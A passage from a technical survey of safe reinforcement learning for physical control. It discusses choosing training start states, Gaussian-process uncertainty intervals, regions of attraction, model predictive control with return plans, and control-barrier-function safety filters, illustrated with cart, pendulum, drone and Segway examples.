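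The classifier can't distinguish an impossible start from one that no controller has solved yet, so the exploring episodes go to both. For a similar reason, the reported safety rates may overstate the share of viable starts that the controllers survive. A start counts as viable only if at least one tested method survived it, so the rates leave out any viable start where every method failed.

### Starts from a failed proof

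Some dangerous starting states are too rare for any of this sampling to find. König and colleagues look for them with the program that could verify one high-reward CartPole controller for only 27 steps. When the program fails to prove a controller safe, their method uses the failed proof as training data.

The proof uses *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state that the system can reach from a whole set of starts. The controllers are decision trees, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold and end in an action, such as a push to the left. For CartPole, the starting set is a box in which each of the four state variables lies between −0.05 and 0.05. Each step of the analysis works as follows:

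1. Cut every box along the tree's thresholds, so that the controller takes a single action throughout each piece.
2. Calculate where each piece moves in one time step, and enclose the result in a new box.
3. Drop any box that lies inside another one with the same action.
4. Check whether any box extends beyond the limits, which are 2.4 units from the centre for the cart and 12 degrees for the pole.

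If all the enclosing boxes stay within the limits, the real system is proven safe. But the boxes are slightly too large, so a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. The cutting also increases the number of boxes, which is why the computer so often runs out of memory.

If a box crosses a limit, the program has found a *counterexample*, a case that appears to contradict the safety claim. The failed state is useless as a training start because the pole has already fallen. König and colleagues therefore record the actions that led to each box and calculate backwards from the failure to find an earlier state. For CartPole they chose to go back ten steps, after also trying two, six and fourteen. The start must be early enough for the controller to avoid the failure. For example, if a cart coasts into a wall at 4 m/s and needs 4 metres to brake, any start less than one second before the impact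 is too late.

Each training episode then starts in one of the counterexample regions with probability ½, and otherwise in an ordinary starting state. Each region is equally likely to be chosen, whatever its size, so a failure that random sampling would almost never find gets as many episodes as a common one. The ordinary starts are meant to keep the controller from forgetting what it has already learned. After 100,000 time steps of training, the program verifies the new controller, and for CartPole it keeps that controller only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

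To measure the value of the counterexamples, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with ordinary starts only:

| Measure | Before | With counterexample starts | With ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, mean number of verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, mean reward (maximum 500) | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

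Further training, combined with the verifier's selection of the better controllers, produced about three quarters of the measured CartPole gain even without counterexamples. With counterexamples, controllers reached about 85 verified steps in two rounds instead of ten. The final advantage of counterexamples may also be larger than the table shows, because the memory limit stopped 40 of the 48 runs that used them and only 26 of the 48 that did not. No CartPole controller passed verification for all 200 steps.

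CartPole's reward counts the steps until failure, so the lower reward means that the controllers with longer proofs failed sooner on average in ordinary runs of up to 500 steps. König and colleagues suspect that this is because the new training episodes ended at step 200. A controller can then let the cart drift towards the end of the track without penalty, as long as the cart reaches it after step 200.

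There was no such loss in MountainCar, a task in which a car in a valley must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The aim is to prove that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every start, not that it avoids a danger. König and colleagues divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and initially proved success for an average of 56% of them. They traced each failure back to its starting interval, so half of the new episodes could begin in intervals where the proof was still missing. In a check with a coarser division, 98.6% of the unproved intervals contained a real run that missed the goal, so false alarms were rare.

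### Starts where the evidence is weakest

Reachability analysis requires known dynamics, but Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, look for useful starting states using only recorded runs. They first train a controller normally and collect 1,000 runs, then use these to calculate two regions, a strict one that allows few violations of the safety rule and a looser one around it. The states between the two are "tentatively unsafe" because the runs are not enough to determine whether the controller is safe there.

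The states are camera images, which are hard to compare directly. A *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct it, lets the method find similar states and generate new ones. The simplest way to use the uncertain states is to place the simulated system directly in them. If that is impossible, a second algorithm works backwards through the records:

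1. Find the recorded states that lie between the two regions.
2. Generate other states that closely resemble them.
3. Look up the ordinary starts whose runs passed through any of these states.
4. Continue training from those starts only.

Prashant and Easwaran judged the result by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of a violation, calculated with the scenario approach described in the previous section:

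| Training | CartPole | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| After the first phase | 21% to 48% | 11% to 41% |
| Second phase, uncertain starts | 10% to 15% | 9% to 18% |
| Second phase, adversarial curriculum | 10% to 19% | 9% to 24% |
| Second phase, ordinary training | 21% to 43% | 20% to 45% |

The upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety, fell by more than half on both tasks, but a limit of 15% still allows about one run in seven to break the rule. The method also assumes that the controller behaves safely from every ordinary start. If it behaves unsafely from one of them, Prashant and Easwaran suggest removing that start from training, which makes the guarantee easier to obtain but leaves the controller untrained there.

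An even simpler signal is how soon an episode ends. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* takes its starts from a few expert demonstrations and gives each start a weight after every episode from it:

weight = max((H − L)/H, δ)

H is the maximum episode length, L is the length of the latest episode, and δ is a small number that keeps every starting state in use. With H = 500, a starting state whose episode ended after 50 steps gets a weight of 0.9, and one whose episode lasted 450 steps gets 0.1. When one state's weight changes, the weights of similar states change by part of that amount. The expert completed the task from each of these states, so recovery is possible from all of them.

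The test was a maze with a narrow passage between pits of lava. Controllers learned much faster from the weighted starts than from starts chosen uniformly from the same demonstrations. A fixed weighting, based on how often random actions ended in lava, led to even faster learning at first. Later in training, its controllers became less robust to new starts, because the states that are dangerous for a controller early in training are not the ones that a better controller still needs to practise. The rule needs care in tasks where success also ends an episode, because it would count starts that lead to quick success as dangerous.

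### Getting a real machine to the chosen start

Most of these methods assume that a system can start in any state, which is realistic only in a simulator. Cao and colleagues started their simulated quadrotor in random states that included rotation at up to 45 radians per second, or about seven turns a second. Nobody can release a real quadrotor by hand in that state. A controller might fly it there, but it would have to be good enough to do so safely, and near the edge of the envelope a small error is enough to put the quadrotor outside. If the learner then fails, the quadrotor may break.

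Even in simulation, early researchers often moved the starting states gradually. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse curriculum of Florensa and colleagues (2017) as beginning close to the goal, where success is easy, and working backwards. Turchetta and colleagues (2020) applied the idea of a curriculum to safety. In their method, curriculum induction, an automatic instructor resets the learner when it gets close to danger, and uses its experience with earlier learners to choose the type of reset.

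Researchers working with physical robots concentrated on returning the robot to its starting state without human help. Leave No Trace, a method from 2017, learns a second controller to do this. As *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) explains, the method also aborts an episode when it predicts that the robot is about to do something irreversible. The return controller is similar to a backup controller, but it is learned, so early in training it may fail or misjudge what it can undo. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes two later methods. VaPRL builds a curriculum of useful starting states, and MEDAL++ learns to undo a task as well as perform it.

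The need to reset scenes still limits robot learning. *CRONOS* (2026) reports that robots learn less from each interaction when people reset the scene less often. Without a reset, each task begins where the last one ended, so the starting states drift away from those the controller was trained on, and some scenes become impossible to recover. Moving only the arm back to its usual position reduces the drift and needs no human help.

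Some targeted starts are possible on hardware. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a robot uses programmed movements to move to the start of the hardest part of a task, such as just before it inserts a pin or grasps scissors. The robot can hold still in these positions and usually try again after a mistake, which a drone about to hit the ground can't do.

The alternative is to practise difficult starts in a simulator and transfer the finished controller to the robot. Yin and colleagues did this for three assembly tasks. Their program generates four kinds of start, in which the robot arm is reaching for an object, close to it, holding it in the air, or almost finished with the task. It discards impossible starts, in which objects collide or don't settle within a few simulator steps. Training draws from all the remaining starts at once. They didn't need to be scheduled from easy to hard, because the controllers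 learned to succeed from the near-goal starts first and from more distant ones later.

A comparison method that took its starting states from 100 demonstrations made some progress when the object always began in almost the same place, but struggled when the object could begin anywhere in a wide area. Demonstrations guarantee viable starting states, but 100 of them may still leave much of the workspace uncovered.

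On the real robot, Yin and colleagues' controllers inserted a peg in 85% of attempts, screwed in a table leg in 56% and fitted a drawer in 15%. Controllers that imitated 100 real demonstrations succeeded in about 2% of attempts at each task. The controllers did not all transfer equally well from simulation, where the drawer controller had succeeded 84% of the time. Only 22% of the peg attempts succeeded with a single grasp. In most of the successful peg attempts, the robot first dropped the peg or had to grasp it again. Dropping a peg does not harm it, but the same drop would break a glass.

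## Exploring only where a model's uncertainty is small enough

A machine that breaks when it fails needs a more careful way to reach difficult states. It can start in states that engineers know are safe, measure how it responds there, and enter new states only once the data show that it can return to the safe ones. To do this, the learner needs a model that gives a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single prediction.

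Suppose the learner knows only that full braking slows the cart by between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². With a braking strength of b, stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so from 4 m/s the cart may need between 3.2 and 5.33 metres. A careful learner has to allow for 5.33. If tests narrow the range to between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s², it has to allow for only 4.21. The true strength is 2 m/s², for which 4 metres are enough. At 4 m/s, the states between 4 and 5.33 metres from the wall are therefore viable, but the learner can't use them until it knows the braking strength more precisely.

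*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of data. More measurements reduce it, but mainly near the states where the learner takes them.

### Gaussian-process regression

Brakes may also grip differently at different speeds. *Gaussian-process regression* can estimate the braking strength b(v) at every speed from a few noisy measurements. It starts from a *prior*, which consists of an expected value and a standard deviation for each speed before any data arrive, plus a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the values at two speeds go together. For the cart, let the expected value be 2 m/s² and the standard deviation 0.25 m/s² at every speed. A common kernel is the squared exponential:

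k(v, v′) = s² exp(−(v − v′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is the prior standard deviation, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation falls as the speeds move apart. With ℓ = 1 m/s, the correlation is 0.61 between the braking strengths at 1 and 2 m/s, but only 0.01 between those at 1 and 4 m/s.

After n measurements, each with random noise of standard deviation λ, the estimate at a point z has this mean and variance:

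μₙ(z) = m(z) + kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σₙ²(z) = k(z, z) − kₙ(z)ᵀ (Kₙ + λ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(z)

The list y contains the measurements, and m contains the prior's expected values at the same points. The list kₙ(z) contains the kernel values between z and each measured point, and the matrix Kₙ contains those between every pair of measured points. In a model of the full dynamics, z is a state together with an action, and each state variable gets its own Gaussian process. Koller and colleagues take the prior's expected values from a rough physics model, so the Gaussian process only has to learn that model's errors.

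The cart then brakes briefly at 1 m/s, with measurement noise of 0.05 m/s². The standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.05 at 1 m/s and to 0.20 at 2 m/s, but stays at 0.25 at 4 m/s.

The measured values y appear in the formula for the mean but not the variance, so as long as the kernel stays the same, the uncertainty depends only on where the learner has measured. If no training episode reaches high speeds, the model's uncertainty there stays large, even if every measurement at low speed matches the prior exactly.

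### Slow starts keep fast states closed

The learner turns the mean and standard deviation into an interval, μ ± βσ, and treats every value inside it as possible. With β = 2, the prior gives the range from 1.5 to 2.5 m/s² at every speed. A cart that stops from 4 m/s passes through all the lower speeds on the way, so the distance it may need is:

∫ v / b_low(v) dv, from v = 0 to v = 4

where b_low(v) is the lower end of the interval at speed v. Suppose each test measures exactly 2 m/s²:

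| Tests so far | Lower limit at 1 m/s | Lower limit at 3 m/s | Lower limit at 4 m/s | Distance to allow from 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.33 m |
| One at 1 m/s | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 5.11 m |
| One at 3 m/s | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 4.74 m |
| Enough for ±0.1 at every speed | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 4.21 m |

If every episode starts 5 metres from the wall, a start at 4 m/s is not allowed at first, and the test at 1 m/s doesn't change that. A thousand more tests at 1 m/s would only lower the worst-case stopping distance for that start to 5.09 metres. A single test at 3 m/s is enough to allow the 4 m/s start. That test was allowed from the beginning, since even the weakest possible brakes would stop the cart from 3 m/s within 3 metres.

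Starting at low speeds is safe but can indefinitely prevent the learner from exploring high-speed states. The most useful test is usually near the limit of what the learner can already prove safe.

### Intervals that hold everywhere at once

With β = 2, each interval contains the true value with about 95% probability if the prior is right. But the calculation above holds only if the lower limit is correct at every speed between 0 and 4 m/s. If the errors at 20 speeds were independent, all 20 intervals would be correct with only about 39% probability. A learner also updates its model many times, and one wrong interval after any update may be enough to cause a crash.

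Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, use a larger multiplier, for which all intervals are correct at all points and after all updates with probability at least 1 − δ:

β = B + √( ln det(I + Kₙ/λ²) + 2 ln(p/δ) )

Here p is the number of state variables, and B is a known limit on the unknown function's *norm*, a measure of complexity that depends on the kernel. Functions that are large or vary quickly have a large norm. The result holds only if the function's norm is at most B and the noise has no extreme outliers. The determinant grows as measurements add information, so β grows during learning.

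For the cart, take B = 2, which implies that the braking strength never differs from 2 m/s² by more than 0.5. With δ = 5%, β is about 5.0 after one test at 1 m/s, so the interval there is ±0.25 instead of ±0.10. After 100 tests at that speed, β has grown to 5.7 but the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.005, so the interval is ±0.03. Prajapat and colleagues also keep only models that fit the intervals from every earlier update. The set of possible models therefore never grows, and a plan that was safe for all of them stays safe.

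The guarantee no longer holds if B is wrong or the kernel is unsuitable, as a later section explains. Even when the assumptions are right, the formula can be so conservative that learning becomes slow. Koller and colleagues therefore set β to 2 in their experiments, which gives up the joint guarantee from their theory.

### The exploration loop

Most methods that explore with such intervals follow the same steps:

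1. Start in a set of states where a backup controller is known to be safe.
2. Use the data so far to calculate which models of the dynamics are still possible.
3. Find sequences of actions that avoid every unsafe state and end in the safe set under all of these models.
4. Among these sequences, choose one that passes through states where the models disagree most.
5. Carry it out, record what happens, update the model and recalculate the safe set.

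The return to the safe set in the third step keeps the learner out of states that are not viable, such as 3 metres from the wall at 4 m/s. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a method for systems with random dynamics, adds a state to the safe set only if the system can both safely reach it from the current set and safely return.

The methods differ in how they represent the safe set, how far ahead they plan and what they do when no safe plan exists.

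### Learning a region of attraction

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues define safety through the *region of attraction*, a set of states from which a controller brings the system to a goal state without leaving the set. For a self-driving car, the goal might be a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. An earlier paper, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), had shown how to learn such a region by experiment for a fixed controller. The 2017 method also improves the controller, which can enlarge the region.

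It relies on a Lyapunov function V, like those of Perkins and Barto, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If the controller lowers V at every step from every state with V(s) ≤ c, these states form a region of attraction. Because the dynamics are uncertain, the method calculates an upper limit U(s, a) on the value of V after taking action a in state s. It can't check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid and demands a margin that covers the gaps:

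U(s, π(s)) < V(s) − (L_V L_f (L_π + 1) + L_V) τ

Here τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point. L_V, L_f and L_π limit how quickly V, the dynamics and the controller's action, respectively, can change between states. If all three limits are 1 and τ is 0.01, V has to fall by more than 0.03 at every grid point. The method looks for the largest c for which V falls by the required amount at every grid point where V(s) ≤ c.

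To learn something new, the system has to take actions that the controller would not choose. Such an action is allowed if U(s, a) ≤ c, because the next state then stays inside the region, from which the controller can bring the system back. Among the allowed state-action pairs, the method picks the one with the widest interval.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove two main results, which hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. The calculated region of attraction always lies inside the true one, so exploration never leaves the true region. After a finite number of measurements, the method has also explored at least as much as a comparison learner that knows the outcome of every action in its safe set to within ε. The comparison learner starts from the same initial safe set, so the theorem doesn't cover states that this learner could not reach from that set.

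The theory assumes that the Lyapunov function is available, that the dynamics are deterministic and that the system can reach any chosen state in the region. It also needs an initial controller that is safe near the goal, which engineers can often design from a rough model. Finding the best controller as the theory requires is computationally infeasible, so the practical version uses an approximate search. This version loses the guarantee on how much the method explores but remains safe, because it still checks each new controller before using it.

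The task in the experiment was to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The motor is too weak to bring the pendulum back up once it leans beyond a certain angle. The initial model assumed too small a mass and ignored friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and was safe only near the top. After 50 measurements, a neural network controller had a much larger region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell while it was learning. The calculated region was inside the true one, which the researchers could check because they had the simulator's equations.

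This experiment also used β = 2, so the check was reliable with high probability for each state individually, but not for the whole region at once. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables, such as this pendulum, which has two.

### Planning a way back at every step

Koller and colleagues replace the grid with a plan that the controller recalculates at every time step, a technique known as *model predictive control*. The safe set can stay small and fixed, because the system may leave it as long as a plan for returning exists.

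The difficult part is predicting several steps ahead when each step adds uncertainty. The method encloses all the states the system might be in within an ellipsoid. To get the next ellipsoid, it moves the current one according to a linear approximation of the model and then enlarges it. For each state variable, the enlargement covers an error of up to:

βσ + (L₁/2) r² + L₂ r

The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre of the ellipsoid. The other two account for approximation errors. Here r is the greatest distance from the centre to any state in the ellipsoid, and L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the dynamics can change. A larger ellipsoid therefore leads to a larger error at the next step, and the uncertainty can grow quickly. To slow this growth, the plan includes corrections that push the system back towards the centre if it drifts.

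A plan of T steps is acceptable if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies inside the safe set. The system carries out only the first action, then plans again. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. Koller and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe set stays safe for any length of time with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the intervals are correct and that the backup controller is safe in the safe set.

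The first exploration test used a simulated pendulum that could start in any state. For each of 300 measurements, the algorithm chose the most informative combination of starting state and action from which a T-step plan led back to the safe set. With T = 1, the pendulum could start no more than one step outside this set, and the algorithm soon stopped learning much. With T = 4, it explored a much larger region. With T = 5, the ellipsoid bounding the predicted final states was often too large to fit inside the safe set, so exploration was slower at first. A longer plan gives the system more time to return but also more time for uncertainty to build up, so the best length changes as the model improves. The results were similar when the pendulum had to continue from its current state.

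In a second experiment, a cart had to carry an upright pole along a rail to a target 0.4 units from the end of the track. Each training run had eight episodes of 50 steps, all starting from the same state, and the researchers repeated it six times. For comparison, they ran a version that limited the predicted risk at each step but kept no plan for returning:

| Steps planned for the task | Failed episodes without return plan | Failed episodes with return plan | Final cost without return plan | Final cost with return plan |
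|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The costs are averages over successful episodes only. With the longest plans, the return plan prevented every failure and raised the cost by only about 7%. With shorter plans, the system stayed safe but performed the task badly.

Each percentage covers 48 episodes. Even if one fixed controller completed 48 episodes without failing, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in less than about 6% of episodes. Here the controller changed between episodes, so the evidence is weaker. Koller and colleagues also designed the backup controllers from the true equations of the simulated systems, which someone working with an unfamiliar machine would not have.

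They plan the task and the return together because correcting a finished plan can lose reward unnecessarily. In their example, a system at position 0 can move one step left, stay or move one step right. The largest reward is on the left, but that position is forbidden. Moving right earns a smaller reward. A correction that picks the allowed action closest to "left" picks "stay", so the system remains at 0 forever. A planner that considers the task and the return together moves right.

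### A limit on predicted risk

SafePILCO, whose training loop the first section describes, also uses Gaussian processes, but it limits the estimated risk of an episode instead of requiring safety under every possible model. Polymenakos and colleagues predict each future state as a bell curve and calculate how much of the curve lies in the unsafe region. They then multiply the chances of being safe at each step and subtract the result from 1 to estimate the risk for the whole episode. A risk of 0.2% at each of 25 steps gives 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 4.9%, which is just within the 5% limit for the car task.

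The training reward includes a penalty for this risk, and the program adjusts the penalty's weight as it learns. This lets the program search for a safer controller after the check blocks an episode.

Describing the future with a single bell curve makes the calculation fast but restricts the starting states. If a pendulum may start far to the left or far to the right, its later positions form two separate groups, and one curve across both would put most of the probability in the empty space between them. Polymenakos and colleagues therefore narrowed the pendulum's range of starting states.

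Besides the cars and the swimming robot, the experiments included a heating system that controls the temperature in two rooms from a shared air supply, tested in a simulator built from real measurements. Over ten repetitions of at most four episodes each, the heating system never broke its constraint, and the check never blocked an episode.

The check is weaker than the one in Koller and colleagues' method in two ways. It covers only the length of the episode and doesn't require a return to a safe set, so a cart that ends its episode 3 metres from the wall at 4 m/s could pass. It also can't cover the random episodes that supply the first data, because the program has no model yet. Random heating for a few hours probably does little harm, but random acceleration near a junction could cause a collision. For hardware that can break, the backup controller used in the other methods is a safer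 source of first data.

### Learning without resets

Koller and colleagues' main learning algorithm returns the system to the safe set before each episode, and many other methods for safe exploration also rely on resets. Prajapat and colleagues instead aim to learn the dynamics in a single continuous run. In their setting, the limits on states and actions are known, the dynamics are unknown, and the random disturbances are bounded.

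A learner with an uncertain model can't be sure of reaching the state it wants to measure. Prajapat and colleagues therefore require each plan to be safe and return to the safe set under every possible model, but to visit an uncertain state under at least one. If the real system behaves as that model predicts, it reaches the uncertain state and measures it. If not, the difference from the prediction provides new information about the dynamics along the way.

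This argument works only if the planner aims for states that are uncertain enough. To guarantee a measurement where the interval is at least ε_c wide, it has to aim for a width of:

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (1 + q + q² + … + qᴴ⁻¹)(ε_c + η)

H is the number of steps planned, η is the largest possible disturbance, and L_w limits how quickly the interval's width changes between states. A small deviation can grow by at most a factor of q in one step. With H = 31, L_w = 0.1 and no disturbances, ε_d is about twice ε_c if q is 0.9, but about 143 times ε_c if q is 1.2. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for systems in which small errors grow, such as a falling pole, unless the controller counteracts that growth.

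The main theorem also assumes a safe set in which the system can move from any state to any other under every possible model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system then never breaks a constraint, and exploration ends after a limited number of rounds. By then, the method can certify almost every truly safe controller that keeps a small distance from the constraints and returns to the safe set within the planned time. It must also be possible to change the controller gradually into one that the method could already certify, without passing through an unsafe controller.

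Learning the dynamics everywhere takes time, and a particular task may not require it. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore stops exploring when the highest reward that any possible model allows is close to a reward it can guarantee under every possible model. It also doesn't have to return to the safe set after each measurement, as long as a safe way back exists. The guarantee for this version holds only if the model is accurate inside the safe set from the start.

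Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulation on a drone following a heart-shaped path in wind, a car on an oval track and a pendulum next to a wall. They measured how far each system strayed in total from the path of a controller that knew the true dynamics. For the drone and the car, this total was about a tenth of what it was with two comparison methods. One did no learning, and the other explored first and then worked on the task, much like ActSafe, a method for neural-network models. Over ten repetitions, the drone and the car never broke a constraint.

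These results don't test the theorem, which requires plans that are safe for every possible model. The program checked only 15 randomly drawn models for the drone and the car, and 50 for the pendulum. In theory, such a sample is allowed if the planner keeps an extra distance from the constraints, but the experiments left out this distance. The researchers instead chose a number of models that worked well.

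Along with knowledge of the safe set, each system started with measurements. The pendulum's model had 27, spread over all the allowed states and actions. The drone's had 256, one for each combination of two values for its eight state and action variables, again across the whole allowed range. On a real drone, someone would have to collect these data, including measurements near the limits, before the safe method could start. Only the car's 64 initial measurements came mainly from near its starting state, which is closer to the situation the method is meant for.

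### What the starting set can ever certify

A method that never leaves its safe set collects data only from inside the set, but it must learn something about the outside to expand the set. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that learning about the outside from such data requires some form of continuity. If the dynamics could change abruptly at the edge of the safe set, no amount of data from inside would show what happens one step beyond it.

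The algorithm assumes a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change between nearby states and actions. It alternates between finding the largest safe set for the current model and using data from that set to rule out as many possible outcomes as it can. The safe set never shrinks, and the model never becomes less certain. The process ends in an equilibrium where more data from the safe set would neither improve the model nor enlarge the set. In tests on classic control tasks, the algorithm reached this equilibrium within a few rounds without breaking a constraint. Ruling out every impossible outcome is computationally infeasible in general, so the practical version uses a simpler test that may fail to exclude some of them.

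The equilibrium can be smaller than the set of viable states, and its size depends partly on the available starting states. For example, suppose the cart's braking strength can't change by more than 0.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed, its measurements are exact, and every episode starts 4.2 metres from the wall. The cart has already braked from 3 m/s and measured 2 m/s² at every speed on the way down. Its braking strength could still fall gradually from 2 m/s² at 3 m/s to 1.5 m/s² at 4 m/s, in which case stopping from 4 m/s would take 4.28 metres. If the operator can only set whole-number speeds, the cart can never safely try 4 m/s under these assumptions, even though stopping from that speed actually takes only 4 metres.

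If the operator can also start an episode at 3.5 m/s, exploration continues, because the cart needs at most 3.12 metres to stop from that speed. Once the cart has measured a deceleration of 2 m/s² there too, the stopping distance to allow from 4 m/s drops to 4.07 metres, so an episode can start at that speed too. With the same brakes and the same wall, smaller steps between starting states can therefore certify starts that larger steps can't.

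A gap between safe states is harder to overcome. Suppose the cart can drive safely on both sides of a pit in the track but can't cross it. If the floor is the same everywhere, measurements from the left side also narrow the intervals on the right, so the model may certify states there that the cart has never visited. The cart still can't drive to them, so *Safe Stochastic Explorer* would leave them out of its safe set, which requires a safe way to reach each state. Yang and colleagues point out that exploration usually grows outwards from the edge of the current set, so it probably stays in the part where it began. Exploring the other part requires starting new episodes there.

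Two safe ways of acting can also be disconnected when no pit divides the states. A drone may pass a pillar on the left or the right and arrive at the same place, but any gradual change from the left route to the right one includes a route that hits the pillar. If the drone can initially certify only left-hand routes, Prajapat and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that it will ever certify a right-hand one, though it may do so if its measurements on the left make the model accurate enough on the right.

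Lifting the cart over the pit solves the problem only if the new starting state is safe. If the floor on the right has a different surface, the old measurements may be little help in predicting how the cart brakes there. The engineers then need a second backup controller known to be safe on the new surface, and the learner has to rebuild its safe set from there.

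## Filters that correct unsafe actions during training

Koller and colleagues plan the task and the safe return together, so engineers who use their method have to build the whole controller around it. A safety filter is separate from the learning algorithm and only corrects the actions that the algorithm proposes, so the same filter can work with many learning algorithms, even one whose first controller is useless.

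### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

Many filters rely on a control barrier function h, as did the expert controller that Cosner and colleagues' networks copied. In the simplest version, the filter allows an action only if it satisfies this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive number α. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. If every action satisfies the condition, then:

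h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−αt)

An episode that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore never leaves the safe set. This only works if every state in the set has at least one available action that satisfies the condition.

For the cart, h = d − v²/4 is the distance that would be left over if it braked at 2 m/s² from now on. When the cart brakes at b m/s², d shrinks by v metres per second and v²/4 shrinks by vb/2, so dh/dt = −v + vb/2. The condition becomes:

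b ≥ 2 − 2αh/v

At 5 metres and 4 m/s, h is 1. With α = 1, the cart has to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. The required braking at 4 m/s depends on the distance and on α:

| Distance at 4 m/s | h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 | 0.5 m/s² | none | none |
| 8 m | 4 | 1 m/s² | none | none |
| 6 m | 2 | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² | none |
| 5 m | 1 | 1.75 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |

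Increasing α gives the learner more freedom, but the filter then intervenes later and less gently, leaving less time to correct an error.

Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, describe a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible. At every moment, it solves this problem:

minimise ½ |a − a_proposed|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

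If the controller proposes braking at 1 m/s² when the condition requires at least 1.5 m/s², the cart brakes at 1.5. A proposal of 1.8 passes unchanged. In a machine with several motors, the action is a point in a space with one dimension per motor. In many machines, the action affects the dynamics linearly, so the allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The filter moves a forbidden action to the nearest point on that boundary, which a computer can calculate quickly enough to run the filter at every step.

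The filter's calculation uses a model of the machine. Suppose the brakes can really deliver only 1.5 m/s². At 5 metres and 4 m/s, the filter requires 1.5 m/s² and the brakes deliver it, so nothing seems wrong. But the cart needs 5.33 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall at 1 m/s. It should have braked fully from 5.33 metres, where the filter required only 1.33 m/s². By the time the required braking exceeds what the brakes can deliver, no action can prevent the collision.

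### Learning the error in the filter's model

More data about how the cart responds would not fix that filter, because h itself is wrong. With brakes of 1.5 m/s², the function should have been d − v²/3. Taylor and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that a barrier function valid for the model is also valid for the real machine. Their method is for a machine that can meet the safety condition but responds differently from the model.

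For example, suppose the brakes deliver only 80% of the commanded braking. The controller can command up to 2.5 m/s², so the cart can still brake at up to 2 m/s². At 5 metres and 4 m/s, the filter commands 1.5 m/s², but the cart brakes at only 1.2 m/s². The margin h then shrinks by 1.6 metres per second instead of the permitted 1. The filter would have to command 1.875 m/s² for the cart to brake at the required 1.5 m/s².

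Taylor and colleagues learn the correction in episodes:

1. Draw a starting state and run an episode with the current filter.
2. Calculate h from the recorded states, and the real value of dh/dt from the changes in h.
3. Add these values to the data from all earlier episodes, and fit a correction to the model's prediction of dh/dt.
4. Build a new filter that uses the corrected prediction.
5. Blend its actions with those of the original filter, giving the new one a weight w between 0 and 1, and begin the next episode.

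The correction has to predict only the error in dh/dt, a single number, whereas a model of the full dynamics must predict the change in every state variable.

The cycle is necessary because a new filter takes the machine to new states. If the data show that a cart's brakes respond more strongly than the model predicted, the corrected filter brakes less. In the next episode, the cart reaches speeds near the wall that the old filter would have prevented, and the correction has no data for those states. Taylor and colleagues therefore increase the weight w gradually to limit how much the behaviour can change between episodes. They choose the weights by hand, based on how much they trust the learned model.

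Blending does not make the training episodes safe, because with w = 0.1, nine tenths of the action still comes from the faulty filter. The new filter may also be wrong in states that no episode has visited.

They first tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The barrier function h limited its tilt and how fast the tilt changed, and the simulated vehicle's mass and electrical properties differed from the model by up to 15%. In the run they show, h fell below zero twice with the original filter but stayed above zero after ten episodes from varied starting states.

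Three training episodes on a real Segway were enough to correct a filter that limited how fast it could tilt. The learned correction was switched off in all three episodes, and the Segway followed a speed profile that had already made it break the limit with the original filter. After training, the corrected filter kept the Segway within the limit on the same profile. The experiment shows that training improved the filter on the task used to collect the data, but it doesn't show safe exploration.

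### How a learning error weakens the safe set

A learned correction is never exact. Suppose the real dh/dt can be lower than predicted by at most ε. The filter then guarantees only that:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε

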